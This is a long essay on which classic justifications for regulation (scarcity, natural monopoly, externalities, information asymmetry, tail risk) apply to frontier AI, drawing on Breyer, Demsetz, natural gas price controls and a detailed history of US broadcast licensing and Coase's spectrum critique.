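# Which justifications for state regulation apply to frontier AI

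## What a justification for regulation has to show

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that develop them. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) counts hundreds of AI-related bills in the United States over the last few years, alongside the European Union's AI Act. Any such law overrides something that companies and their customers would otherwise agree between themselves, so it needs a justification. Economists and lawyers worked out most of the accepted justifications in older industries such as railways, gas, electricity and broadcasting, and it is not obvious which of them apply to frontier AI.

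### Frontier models and their makers

A frontier model is essentially a very large list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how a computer turns an input (a question, a photograph, a page of code) into an output. Developers set these numbers through training, in which computers run the model on vast amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjust the weights until the outputs improve. Inference is running the finished model to answer someone's request. The company pays for training before it has sold anything, and pays for inference each time somebody uses the model. Both steps need computing power, or compute, which researchers often count in arithmetic operations and which comes mostly from specialised chips in large data centres.

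Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. They can then watch how customers use the model, cut a customer off, or withdraw the model. Others publish the weights. Anyone can download, run and modify these open-weight models, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A regulator's order to withdraw such a model therefore achieves little once thousands of people have copies.

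As of December 2026, the strongest models open to the public come from three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot and are some months behind. Cost is one reason there are so few companies. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, report the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that models of this kind cost so much to create that only a few firms can compete. But having few firms does not establish that anything has gone wrong, since many industries have three or four large firms and no special regulator.

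### The market-failure approach

In the standard economic argument, two parties trade voluntarily only if each expects to benefit. A trade that harms nobody else therefore leaves people better off by their own judgment, and a rule that blocks it needs a justification. A market failure is a condition under which this reasoning does not hold, because voluntary exchange leaves achievable gains unrealised or imposes uncompensated losses.

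Stephen Breyer, a Harvard law professor who later became a Supreme Court justice, built a theory of regulation on this baseline. His *Analizando el fracaso en la regulación* (Breyer 1979), the Spanish edition of a Harvard Law Review article, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the government to step in, who must point to an important public aim that the unregulated market cannot achieve. Breyer starts there for mostly practical reasons, because under competitive prices the government does not have to collect information centrally and firms gain by producing more cheaply. He also separates the justification of a rule from its cause. The economist George Stigler explained much regulation as something that firms obtain for their own benefit, which is known as regulatory capture. Breyer answers that even where this is true, a programme's defenders still have to appeal to the public interest,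 and that appeal can be judged on its merits.

Five justifications come up in arguments about frontier AI:

- Scarcity: people want more of a resource than exists, so the state has to decide who may use it.
- Natural monopoly: one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could, which leaves no competitor to hold its prices down.
- Externality: making or using a product imposes costs on people who had no part in the deal.
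- Information asymmetry: buyers or officials cannot cheaply find out something important that the seller knows.
- Catastrophic tail risk: there is a small or unknown chance of a harm too large for anyone to compensate.

Breyer ranks these justifications rather differently. Natural monopoly, side effects on outsiders and poor information are among his main ones. He counts scarcity, such as that of television licences, among the minor ones, which he does not find persuasive on their own, and he warns that an existing regulatory programme may itself have caused the shortage. His list has no heading for catastrophe, which would fit awkwardly somewhere between harm to outsiders and his remarks on how badly people judge low probabilities.

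Some people defend regulation on grounds other than efficiency, such as a fairer distribution of income or democratic control over powerful companies. Breyer himself mentions distrust of a monopoly's social and political power, and Carvão and colleagues hold that no policy analysis is free of value judgements. These grounds may be good, but they need their own arguments, because proving or disproving a market failure does not settle whether they are sound.

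### Matching the rule to the reason

A sound justification does not support every rule that its defenders happen to like. Breyer, in *Regulation and Its Reform*, the book that he was already writing in 1979 and that the article summarises, gives one chapter the title "Match and Mismatch" and follows it with chapters on airlines, trucking, natural gas, pollution and telecommunications. His idea is that each instrument of regulation has typical defects, which turn up in industry after industry, so that one can say in advance roughly which instrument suits which problem. The article pairs them tentatively:

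| Problem | Remedy that Breyer proposes | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Natural monopoly | Price control based on the firm's costs | Workable for one large firm with steady costs and demand; no alternative is clearly better |
| Windfall gains to owners of a cheap old supply | Taxes, or no regulation | A tax takes the windfall and still lets the price rise until supply meets demand |
| Harm to outsiders | Taxes, tradable rights, negotiation | A charge rewards every further reduction in harm; a fixed limit rewards none beyond the limit |
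| "Excessive" competition | Antitrust law only | The justification is empty; antitrust law covers predatory pricing |
| Poor information | Compulsory disclosure | Buyers keep their choice, so a badly drawn rule does less damage |

The American natural gas industry is a good example of a mismatch. Pierce (1988), *Reconstituting the Natural Gas Industry from Wellhead to Burnertip*, begins from a real market failure. Gas travels economically only by pipeline, and a pipeline's economies of scale are large enough to make it a natural monopoly. In 1935 the Federal Trade Commission documented how pipeline companies used this position against both the producers who sold them gas and the distributors who bought it. Congress first considered making the pipelines common carriers, required to carry anyone's gas on equal terms. The pipeline companies objected because they wanted protection from competition,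 and they got the Natural Gas Act of 1938 instead, which treated them as public utilities and gave the Federal Power Commission control over their rates and sales.

In 1954 the Supreme Court held that the same Act also required the Commission to control the prices charged by independent gas producers. The monopoly was in transporting gas, and nobody had found a market failure among the producers, who numbered in the thousands.

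The Commission first calculated costs one producer at a time. By 1960 it had finished ten cases and had 2,900 waiting. It then set regional price ceilings based on average historic costs, while the cost of finding new gas was rising. Older gas had a lower ceiling than newer gas, and pipelines charged customers a price based on the average cost of their gas. In Pierce's example, new gas costs $2.00 a unit to find and produce, and a pipeline buys half its supply as old gas at $1.00. The pipeline then charges $1.50 plus transport. Customers demand gas based on the $1.50 price, but producers need $2.00 to supply more. Demand therefore exceeds supply even if officials have estimated every cost correctly.

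An acute shortage followed in the 1970s. Producers preferred to look for gas they could sell within their own state, where the federal price ceilings did not apply, and many manufacturers moved their plants to where that gas was. Pierce estimates that consumers lost between $2.5 billion and $5 billion a year. The Commission now had to ration gas as well as price it. It told pipelines to cut off customers with interruptible contracts first, and Breyer recounts that the Piedmont Natural Gas Company discovered that twenty hospitals had such contracts.

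Pierce blames the gas shortage outright on price controls. Breyer agrees that higher prices in uncontrolled markets made the shortage worse, but finds it hard to say how much more gas would have been found under a higher ceiling. Both conclude that price ceilings could at most have shifted windfall gains from the owners of old gas to consumers, and that a tax does this without creating a shortage. The United States changed course, as did other countries. Rose (2014), in *Learning from the Past*, describes how governments worldwide largely or entirely dismantled price and entry controls in industries with many competing firms, including gas production, trucking and airlines.

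### Why a market failure is not enough

Even if the market failure is real and the policy instrument fits it, the case for regulating is still incomplete, because officials have limited knowledge and interests of their own. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a free-enterprise economy would invest too little in invention, and concluded that the government, or some other body that does not seek profit, would have to finance it. Demsetz (1969), in *Information and Efficiency*, replied that Arrow had examined the market closely and the government hardly at all. He called this the "nirvana approach", which judges a real institution against an ideal one when the only available choice is between real ones. Economists now usually call it the nirvana fallacy.

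The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), a sympathetic account, describes three errors that Demsetz found in this way of reasoning. The first, the "grass is greener" error, is to infer from a flaw in the market that an unexamined government programme would do better. The second, the "free lunch" error, is to ignore what it would cost to fix the flaw. Arrow thought it inefficient that people cannot trade away every risk, but markets in risk cost money to run, and where the cost exceeds the benefit, no achievable gain has been lost. The third is to wish that people were different, for instance that they took as much care when insured as when uninsured.

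Demsetz did not conclude that markets always do better, and his argument does not imply it. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that certain markets in risk were missing because they would cost more than they were worth. The Fraser Institute goes further and treats their absence as a market success. This looks like the same fallacy in reverse, because a missing market is not evidence of success or failure until somebody has compared the costs. The comparison should also include government inaction. *What Is Government Failure*, an article on the Yale Journal on Regulation's website, rejects the sharp distinction between government action and inaction as artificial.

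Nuclear power is a case where the danger was real and regulation may still have made things worse. Bryan and Teodoridis write that in the 1950s researchers were working on dozens of reactor types with very different safety profiles. By 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and safety rules favored the same designs. The world's nuclear industry ended up with light-water reactors, which even then did not look like the most promising type for efficiency or safety. The example is limited because the reactors that were never built have no accident records to compare. But it shows how a rule based on what is known at the time can prevent research that would have improved that knowledge.

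Breyer concludes that price control is worthwhile only when the market failure is serious, because regulators cannot reproduce the price signals of a competitive market.

### Four questions for any justification

Breyer's matching and Demsetz's comparison of real institutions lead to four questions:

1. Is the condition present?
2. Would prices, contracts or existing law already deal with it?
3. Which instrument does it support?
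4. Which instruments does it not support?

Whether the condition is present is a factual question about a particular market, and a general sense of danger is not enough to answer it. Bryan and Teodoridis ask regulators to name the precise market failure and explain why market incentives make it worse. They argue, for example, that the worry that AI models are hard to control does not yet identify a market failure, because companies competing to sell better coding assistants may make their models more controllable for purely commercial reasons. If competition does not have that effect, the regulator has a specific failure to point to.

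Existing remedies are easy to overlook. An "unregulated" market still operates under antitrust law, as Breyer notes, and people who suffer harm can sue, although lawsuits are expensive and the victims may have too little at stake to bring one. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, add four private mechanisms: insurance, auditing, procurement standards and investors' due diligence. An insurer can charge careful firms less and refuse to cover the careless. They describe a firm's view of a risky AI investment with the formula

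RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

where RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) the expected return, σ(X) the spread of possible returns (their standard deviation) and λ the firm's dislike of risk. Better information about σ(X) improves the firm's decision. But E(X) normally counts only the firm's own returns, so a loss that falls on strangers does not enter the sum unless an insurance premium, a contract or a court judgment sends the bill back to the firm. The authors accept that market forces alone cannot adequately protect the public.

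They also call business customers' uncertainty about AI risk a market failure, but uncertainty alone does not meet Demsetz's standard for one. Information costs money to produce, so uncertainty is a market failure only where somebody could reduce it for less than the reduction is worth.

The choice of regulatory instrument depends on the reason for regulating, even among people who agree that regulation is needed. Breyer takes the example of workplace safety. Different supporters of regulation may think that accidents impose costs on people outside the employment contract, that workers do not know the risks, that workers are too weak to bargain over the risks, or that workers misjudge danger even when they have the facts. Only the concern that workers do not know the risks leads naturally to publishing more information.

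Bryan and Teodoridis distinguish between restricting a new technology in advance, withdrawing it from the market afterwards, and holding companies liable for harm. In principle any of these can align a company's incentives with the public interest, and which works best depends on what the regulator knows at the time. They prefer liability, with advance restrictions only for harms that are specific, foreseeable and preventable. That seems reasonable when money can repair the harm and the company can afford to pay. The case for liability is weaker for other harms, and they themselves cite theoretical work by Acemoglu and Lensman in which irreversible, correlated harms can justify keeping a technology out of high-risk sectors until lower-risk sectors have tried it.

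Government approval of each model before release would be a form of what Breyer calls "individualized screening", the method regulators use for new medicines and nuclear plants. Breyer finds recurrent problems with this method. The best-qualified experts often have ties to the industry, and agencies hold new products to stricter standards than products already on sale.

A good reason for one rule easily makes related rules seem justified, so the rules it does not support need separate attention. The pipeline monopoly justified some control over pipelines, perhaps no more than a duty to carry everyone's gas. It did not justify price ceilings for producers, which the Commission nonetheless enforced for more than two decades under the same Act. Similarly, evidence that buyers cannot judge the safety of an AI model would support making developers disclose their test results, but not limiting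 how many companies may train such models.

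## How scarcity became the reason to license broadcasters

Every radio and television station in the United States needs a federal licence, and for decades the licence carried duties about what the station broadcast. Newspapers need no licence and have no such duties. The usual reason given for the difference is that usable radio frequencies are scarce, so the state has to decide who gets them. Breyer counts scarcity among the minor justifications for regulation. The argument began with a real technical problem, but by 1969 the Supreme Court had accepted it as a reason for officials to supervise how stations covered politics.

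### Interference

A radio transmitter sends out a wave, whose frequency is the number of times it swings back and forth per second. American regulators in the 1920s measured frequency in kilocycles, or thousands of swings per second (now called kilohertz). A tuned receiver lets through waves near one frequency and rejects the rest.

If two stations in the same city both transmit at 750 kilocycles, a listener who tunes to that frequency hears both programmes at once. Adjusting the set can't separate them, because it distinguishes stations only by frequency. This is interference, and *The Myth of Scarcity in the Broadcasting Sector* (Trouillard, 2024) describes the result as a blurred signal. The interference happens in the receiver, not in the air, so it depends on where the listener is and how strong each signal is there.

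Two stations can share a frequency if they are far enough apart or take turns. Stations on neighbouring frequencies can also interfere with each other, because each programme takes up a narrow band of frequencies. The Commerce Department therefore spaced its channels 10 kilocycles apart in the 1920s, which made room for 96 channels between 550 and 1500 kilocycles. Better equipment can make room for more stations, but there is a limit with any given equipment.

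### From the Radio Act of 1912 to the breakdown of 1926

Congress first required radio licences in the Radio Act of 1912, mainly to carry out an international treaty. Broadcasting did not yet exist, and radio's users were ships, telegraph operators and the government. The U.S. Supreme Court later said in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (*NBC*, 1943) that interference was rare before the First World War because there were more than enough frequencies for everybody.

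Regular broadcasting began in Pittsburgh in November 1920. *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (Hazlett, 1990) reproduces counts of 28 stations at the end of 1921 and 576 a year later. The Commerce Department, under Secretary Herbert Hoover, at first put them all on two frequencies.

Hoover began to refuse licences where he expected interference. In 1923, in *Hoover v. Intercity Radio*, a federal court held that he could not refuse a qualified applicant, although he could still choose the station's frequency and hours. After conferences in 1923 and 1924, the Department opened the 96 channels, assigned each station to one of them, and fitted in more stations by limiting their power or making them share time. According to Hazlett, it also kept refusing to process applications, in defiance of the court. *Radio Regulation Revisited* (Moss and Fein, 2003) describes how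 a newcomer could still buy an existing station, because the Department usually reassigned the licence to the buyer with little debate. By November 1925 there were almost 600 stations, with at least one on every channel, and another 175 applications.

None of this had a secure legal basis. Hoover tried to penalise the Zenith Radio Corporation for using a frequency that the Department had not assigned to it. In April 1926, in *United States v. Zenith*, a federal court in Illinois held that the 1912 Act gave him no power to restrict a station's frequency, power or hours. That contradicted the 1923 ruling. Hoover did not appeal. He asked the acting Attorney General, William Donovan, for an opinion, and on 8 July Donovan sided with the Illinois court. The next day Hoover abandoned his efforts to regulate radio and urged stations to regulate themselves.

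Over the next seven months, almost 200 new stations began broadcasting on any frequency they liked, while existing stations changed frequency and raised their power at will. "With everybody on the air, nobody could be heard," the U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *NBC*.

### The Acts of 1927 and 1934

President Coolidge asked Congress for a radio law in December 1926 and signed the Radio Act on 23 February 1927. It created a five-member Federal Radio Commission, which could grant a licence when this served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". A licence cost nothing, lasted at most three years, and let the holder use a frequency without owning it. The Act also barred foreigners from holding licences, and it required a station that gave or sold time to one candidate for office to offer the same to the others.

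The Communications Act of 1934 moved these powers to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which also took over telephone and telegraph regulation. The Act left the 1927 rules for radio largely unchanged. It also forbade the FCC to censor broadcasts, which was in tension with the agency's duty to choose licensees in the public interest.

### The rival reading of 1926

By the U.S. Supreme Court's own account in *NBC*, the Commerce Department assigned frequencies to radio stations until July 1926. The Court's later opinion in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969) was therefore inaccurate in saying that before 1927 the allocation of frequencies was "left entirely to the private sector, and the result was chaos". That passage is the best-known statement of the traditional view that the crowded months of 1926 and 1927 proved that radio needs government control.

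The economist Thomas Hazlett draws a different lesson from the same events in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (1998). He describes the earlier system as "priority in use", in which whoever first used a frequency in an area kept it and the Department kept others off. Chaos came when the Department stopped doing so. On this reading, the chaos came from the lack of an enforceable right to exclude others, which the courts had started to provide.

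His main evidence is *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station*, an Illinois state court case. The Chicago Tribune's station, WGN, had broadcast on a wavelength of 302.8 metres (about 990 kilocycles) since December 1925, according to the study guide StudyBuddy Pro. In September 1926 a competitor moved to the same or nearly the same frequency. The Tribune argued that it had used the frequency first, had spent money on the station, and had an audience that knew where to find it. In November the court ordered the competitor to stay at least 50 kilocycles away from WGN's frequency. That winter the magazine *Radio Broadcast* reported that courts were upholding "priority rights to wavelengths" and that more such decisions would follow.

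Congress cut this development short in 1926 with a joint resolution denying private claims to own frequencies, and the 1927 Act made the denial permanent. Senator Clarence Dill, who wrote the Act, later said that Congress had meant from the beginning "to prevent private ownership of wave lengths or vested rights of any kind". Hazlett sees this as a bargain in which established broadcasters got free licences and protection from new competitors, and politicians got influence over a powerful new medium. According to Dill, commercial broadcasters were the first to suggest the public-interest standard.

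Hoover's conduct fits this account fairly well. He had wanted a licensing law for years, and he let the Zenith ruling stand when he could have appealed. In his memoirs, quoted in a Hoover Institution review of Hazlett's later book, he complained that one obstacle to legislation had been "the very success of the voluntary system we had created". This evidence suggests that he may have wanted the chaos, but does not prove it.

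Other historians doubt that *Oak Leaves* mattered so much. In *What Congressmen Knew and When They Knew It*, Twight (1998) argues that crediting the case with causing the Act gets the chronology of Congress's decisions wrong. Hazlett replied in *Oak Leaves and the Origins of the 1927 Radio Act* (1998) that the case "helped motivate" Congress, and that Twight's evidence supports the rest of his own account.

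In the Senate hearings of January 1926, which Moss and Fein quote, Senator Robert Howell was already proposing to make broadcasters disclaim any vested right in the ether. This was three months before *Zenith* and ten months before *Oak Leaves*, so Twight seems to be right that Congress did not need the Illinois ruling to turn it against private ownership. But the hearings also show that senators knew private rights were possible and meant to prevent them, which is the more important part of Hazlett's case.

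Why they wanted to prevent them is less clear. Moss and Fein think the main motive was fear of concentrated political power. At the same hearings, Senator James Couzens asked whether one company could buy all the stations in Chicago, which had more than forty. Representative Luther Johnson told the House in 1926 that if a trust bought every newspaper in the country, competitors could start new ones, but that nobody could start new radio stations because their number was limited. The ban on foreign licensees also fits this motive better than it fits a bargain to enrich broadcasters, because it left them with fewer potential buyers for their stations.

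Moss and Fein concede that some facts favour Hazlett. Congress regulated every user of radio, although only broadcasters could sway an election. The government also declined to widen the broadcast band, which would have made room for more voices but which the large radio corporations opposed. The motives for regulation were probably mixed.

Both sides accept that somebody had to enforce exclusive use of a frequency. It is unknown whether courts could have done this without a commission. *Oak Leaves* was an order from a single state court, radio signals cross state lines, and the 1927 Act replaced court enforcement with a commission about three months later.

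### The network case

The FCC's first big test in the Supreme Court was about contracts between national networks and their affiliated stations. At the end of 1938, 341 of the country's 660 commercial stations were affiliated with national networks, and these stations used more than 97% of all night-time broadcasting power. Their contracts often forbade them to carry another network's programmes. In the autumn of 1939 the Mutual network had exclusive rights to the World Series and offered the games to NBC and CBS affiliates in towns that had no other station. NBC and CBS invoked their contracts to stop the affiliates from carrying the games, and thousands of people could not hear them.

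The Communications Act gave the FCC no express power over contracts between stations and networks. The Commission therefore used its licensing power, announcing that it would refuse a licence to any station with such a contract. The networks sued, arguing that the FCC was a kind of traffic officer whose job was to stop stations from interfering with each other.

In *NBC* the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this view of the Commission's job. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the Act also put on the Commission "the burden of determining the composition of that traffic". He reasoned that if two applicants want the same frequency and both have the money and technical skill to use it, the Commission cannot choose between them on those grounds and has to compare the service each would give the public. He also imagined a town with room for only two stations, where one man gets both licences and broadcasts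 the same service on each. The stations would not interfere with each other, but the town would lose half of what its frequencies could provide.

The Court rejected the networks' free-speech claim for a similar reason. Frankfurter wrote that radio "inherently is not available to all", so the government has to turn some people away. Refusing a license on public-interest grounds therefore does not violate the First Amendment. He added that the case would be "wholly different" if the Commission chose among applicants by their political, economic or social views.

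Justice Frank Murphy dissented. He agreed that the government must regulate and ration radio to prevent chaos, but found no power in the Act to reorganise the networks' business. He thought the Court should be especially careful about reading such a power into it, because events in Europe had shown that radio could be an instrument of oppression.

### The fairness doctrine and *Red Lion*

By then regulators had been judging programmes for more than a decade. In 1928 the Federal Radio Commission declared, in a passage Moss and Fein quote, "There is not room in the broadcast band for every school of thought". It concluded that particular creeds should normally be aired on existing general stations, which should treat opposing views fairly. It enforced this policy by refusing to renew licences. After 1940 the FCC went further and forbade stations to express their own opinions at all, a rule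 it later dropped.

A 1949 FCC report gave the policy, known as the fairness doctrine, its lasting form. Stations had to give adequate coverage to public issues and reflect the opposing views accurately. If no sponsor would pay for the other side, the station had to carry it at its own expense, and if nobody supplied a suitable programme, the station had to find one. The doctrine was much broader than the equal-time rule for candidates, because it covered any controversial issue of public importance at any time.

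The FCC also required stations to let people answer personal attacks. Under the version of this requirement it wrote into regulations in 1967, a station that carried an attack on someone's honesty or character during a discussion of a public issue had a week to notify that person, send a script, tape or summary of the attack, and offer time to reply. A station that endorsed a candidate also had to offer the other candidates time to reply.

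*Red Lion* began with an attack of this sort. On 27 November 1964 WGCB, a Pennsylvania station owned by the Red Lion Broadcasting Company, carried a fifteen-minute talk by the Reverend Billy James Hargis. He discussed Fred Cook, who had written a book critical of Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate in that month's presidential election. Hargis said that Cook had lost a newspaper job for making false accusations against city officials, had then written for a magazine with Communist ties, and had produced the book to "smear and destroy" Goldwater. Cook asked for free time to reply, and the station refused. The FCC ordered the station to give him the time whether or not he paid.

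One federal appeals court upheld that order, while another struck down the 1967 regulations as a violation of free speech. The U.S. Supreme Court decided the two cases together in June 1969 and sided with the FCC in both.

The broadcasters had warned that stations would avoid controversy altogether if they had to give away airtime after every attack or endorsement. The Court called this speculative and said it could reconsider if experience showed the rules reduced coverage. It added that the FCC could require timid stations to cover public issues.

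### The argument in premises

*NBC* and *Red Lion* together give the scarcity argument its standard form:

1. Radio frequencies are limited, because stations too close together in frequency and place spoil each other's reception.
2. More people want to broadcast than the frequencies can accommodate.
3. The government must therefore choose who broadcasts.
4. The government may therefore also impose duties on what the chosen broadcasters put on the air.

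The limit on frequencies supports traffic rules about who may transmit, where, on what frequency, at what power and at what hours. *Red Lion* compares these rules to limits on the loudness of sound trucks (vans that carry loudspeakers through city streets), which apply whatever the speaker is saying. Excess demand means that some people will also have to go without. In the Court's example, 100 people want licences but there are only 10 frequencies, so 90 of them will be disappointed. The shortage does not determine what the other ten should broadcast.

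Both decisions justify regulating content on the premise that the government must choose who may broadcast, but their reasoning differs. In *NBC*, officials need some basis for choosing, and because applicants are often tied on technical merit, officials have to consider the service, and therefore the programmes, that each would provide. *Red Lion* starts from what licensees owe everyone else. A licensee has no better constitutional right to the frequency than the people the government turned away, so the government may require him to act as a "proxy or fiduciary", holding the frequency partly on behalf of others. The Court observed that the government could have made all the applicants share each frequency by the day or the week. That would take more from a station than a duty to give Fred Cook a few minutes.

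The U.S. Supreme Court considered the objection that frequencies were no longer scarce. According to FCC figures for August 1968, stations in the hundred largest markets had taken or applied for all 264 commercial channels in the older VHF television band, but 84 of the 297 in the newer UHF band were still free. The Court answered first that demand for radio frequencies of all kinds was growing as fast as technology could make room for it. It then said that the rules could stand even where channels were vacant, because existing broadcasters owed their audiences and network ties to "a preferred position conferred by the Government". This second argument justifies the duties mainly by the government's earlier choice of licensees and relies little on a shortage of frequencies.

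Trouillard reads the decision in much this way. She argues that all media are more or less scarce, and that the fairness doctrine was defensible because the state had given some broadcasters a legal entitlement and denied it to others. Scarcity still mattered, because it was the reason for having the government choose who could broadcast, and that choice justified the duties placed on broadcasters. A Senate committee wrote in 1959 that it would gladly have dropped the equal-time rule if available frequencies had not limited the number of stations.

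The Court did not approve every kind of supervision, and said that a ban on a particular programme, or an official view dominating the air, would raise more serious constitutional questions. But it said very little about why the ten broadcasters out of the hundred had to be chosen by officials rather than by some other method, a question the economist Ronald Coase had raised ten years earlier.

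## How economists answered the scarcity argument, and what survived

Leo Herzel, a law student at the University of Chicago, asked before Coase did why officials should pick the broadcasters. His *"Public Interest" and the Market in Color Television Regulation* (1951) proposed that the FCC lease channels to the highest bidder for a fixed period. Hazlett recounts that Herzel got the idea from a book by Abba Lerner on how a socialist state could use prices to distribute resources, though Coase had assumed it came from Chicago's free-market economists.

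Coase, a British economist who had studied the BBC's monopoly, liked the proposal but did not accept it at once. Medema (2024), in *What Happened on Blackstone Avenue?*, quotes a 1956 lecture in which Coase worried that using one frequency affects the use of others, so a single landlord, presumably the FCC, might have to control them all. By 1959 he thought he had an answer, which he published in "The Federal Communications Commission".

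### The four premises

At the time, the FCC gave licences away after comparative hearings, in which rival applicants argued over who would serve the public better. Defenders of this system argued that frequencies were limited and more people wanted them than could have them, so officials should choose who got licences and impose duties about content on those they chose. Coase's reasoning applies to each step of this argument.

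He accepted that frequencies are limited but denied that this makes them unusual. Almost every resource is scarce in the economist's sense that people would use more of it than exists if it were free. Land, labour and capital are scarce, but he wrote, in a passage that Trouillard quotes, that this "of itself, does not call for government regulation". Newsprint is scarce too, yet no American agency licenses newspapers.

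How far applicants outnumber frequencies depends on the price, which was zero. In *Red Lion*'s example, 100 people want ten frequencies. As the price rises, some of them drop out, and at a price just above what the eleventh-highest bidder would pay, only ten are left. The other ninety still go without, but officials don't have to compare the applicants' merits.

Coase blamed the broadcasting chaos of 1926 on missing property rights, which implied that the government could prevent a repeat without choosing who broadcasts. The Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (2023) reproduces his comparison with land. Without property rights, one person could plant a crop, a second could build a house on top of it, and a third could tear down the house to make a parking lot. Coase thought it would be a mistake to blame private enterprise for this mess. In his view, the government has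 to define rights and settle disputes about them, and then anyone who wants the land has to pay its owner.

A market of this kind already existed in radio. The 1927 Act ruled out private ownership of frequencies, but *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* (Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2011) points out that stations had been sold, along with their licences, since the 1920s. The hearings decided who got a licence for free, and anyone who wanted it later bought it.

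The last premise, that official choice of licensees justifies duties about content, is mistaken because who holds a frequency is a separate question from how the holder uses it. The government could auction a licence that requires the holder to air both sides of a controversy, and bidders would offer less for it. It could also choose licensees itself without regulating their programmes. A duty about content therefore needs its own justification, however licences are allocated.

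Coase also wanted prices, rather than the FCC, to determine whether a frequency went to the police, a taxi company, an oil prospector or a television station. The agency could not know what each user knew about its own business, and it had no measure of what each use was worth. Dallas Smythe, a former chief economist of the FCC, objected that markets work only where competition is close to perfect. Coase replied that official allocation also costs money, misallocates frequencies and can encourage monopoly, so a market with quite imperfect competition might still be preferable. Ten years later, Demsetz also criticized comparisons that count the flaws of markets but not those of regulation.

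Moss and Fein found that members of Congress in the 1920s feared a few owners would control political speech. An auction does not prevent this, because the same company could be the highest bidder for every station in a town. But this is a reason to limit how many stations one company may own, and it would apply equally if frequencies were plentiful and one company had bought all the popular stations.

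### Interference as a bargain between two stations

Scarcity and interference are different problems. Trouillard compares interference to two people trying to sit on the same bench, who get in each other's way however many benches there are. Coase showed that the two people can often settle the conflict themselves once they know who owns the bench.

Coase took his example from *Sturges v. Bridgman*, an 1879 English case in which a confectioner's machinery disturbed the doctor next door. Suppose it would cost the doctor $200 to move his consulting room and the confectioner $100 to stop the machinery. If the doctor has the right to quiet, the confectioner will not pay enough to buy it, and the machinery stops. If the confectioner has the right to make noise, the doctor pays him between $100 and $200 to stop, and the machinery still stops.

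The same reasoning applies to radio. Suppose station A's signal spills onto the neighbouring frequency and costs station B $200,000 a year in lost advertising. A filter on A's transmitter would stop the interference. Both stations earn enough to stay on the air whatever happens.

| Yearly cost of filter | Who has the right | What the stations do | Effect on A | Effect on B | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
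| $100,000 | B, to clear reception | A fits the filter | −$100,000 | 0 | $100,000 |
| $100,000 | A, to transmit as it does | B pays A $150,000 to fit the filter | +$50,000 | −$150,000 | $100,000 |
| $300,000 | B, to clear reception | A pays B $250,000 to put up with the interference | −$250,000 | +$50,000 | $200,000 |
| $300,000 | A, to transmit as it does | No deal, and the interference continues | 0 | −$200,000 | $200,000 |

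The payments in the table are midpoints, and any sum between the cost of the filter and B's loss would work. The stations fit the filter whenever it costs less than B's loss, whoever has the right, and the assignment of the right decides only who pays. When the filter costs $300,000, living with the interference is cheaper, which is why Coase thought regulators should aim for the most valuable use of the spectrum rather than the least interference.

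The result depends on bargaining being cheap. Suppose lawyers and engineers would charge $120,000 to negotiate and write a contract. A deal can save the stations at most the difference between F and L, which is $100,000 in every row, so they make no deals. If A has the right and the filter costs $100,000, B loses $200,000 that the filter would have saved. If B has the right and the filter costs $300,000, A has to buy it to prevent a loss of $200,000. Each assignment of the right therefore leads to the wrong outcome in one of the two cases. Whoever defines the rights has to guess which use is worth more, because the stations will not correct a mistake.

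Bargaining is hardest when many people are involved. Coase's example was smoke from several sources that harms many people. Finding out who is responsible may be costly, each victim may have too little at stake to sue, and negotiation among all of them may be practically impossible. He concluded that such cases weaken the argument for property rights and strengthen the argument for general regulations. Drawing on Coase's letters, Medema argues that this passage was probably not in the first draft, and that Coase added it after his friend Duncan Black pointed out how complicated group bargaining becomes.

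Two other early readers worried about blackmail. David Cavers, a Harvard law professor, noted that someone with a right to cause a nuisance might threaten one just to be paid to stop. Aaron Director, who edited the journal, could imagine an industry growing up to produce vibrations for the same purpose. Coase added a footnote admitting that people may waste resources to establish a claim. If the rights are complete, the danger seems smaller in radio than in Director's example, because a newcomer must acquire a right to transmit before being paid for silence.

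Coase thought that interference disputes usually involve few parties, and for broadcasting he was mostly right. A station may have a hundred thousand listeners, but it has a reason to bargain for them because it loses advertising when they tune out. It represents them imperfectly, since advertisers may value a programme less than its audience does.

Some engineers and lawyers accept the logic but doubt that anyone can define the rights. Dale Hatfield and Phil Weiser, whom Hazlett and colleagues quote, count as many as seven dimensions for measuring a radio frequency, against two or three for land. AM signals are especially difficult because their reach changes with the time of day, the season and the solar cycle. Hazlett and colleagues answer that regulators face the same physics, and deal with it by leaving wide gaps that nobody may use. This rebuts the claim that physics rules out a market,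 but it doesn't show that a market would be cheaper for every kind of signal, and AM radio looks like the hardest case.

### Why reform took decades

When Coase presented his proposal to the FCC in December 1959, Commissioner Philip Cross asked him, "Is this all a big joke?" In 1962 the Rand Corporation, a think tank, commissioned Coase and two colleagues to work out the details, but it suppressed their report after a warning about its political implications, and the report did not come out until 1995. In 1977 two FCC commissioners said auctions were as likely to be adopted as the Easter Bunny was to win the Preakness, a horse race.

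Hazlett lists attempts to charge for licences going back to 1927, including a fee that the House of Representatives passed in 1932. The FCC imposed its own fees in the early 1970s, but the courts held that it had no authority to do so and made it refund the money. Presidents of both parties asked for auctions or fees, but Congress kept refusing.

Licensees had the most obvious reason to be content, since they had free licences and protection from competitors in what was close to a government-enforced cartel. Until the 1980s, according to the Fraser Institute, an FCC authorisation specified the service, the technology and even the business model, and established operators routinely opposed anyone who applied to do something new.

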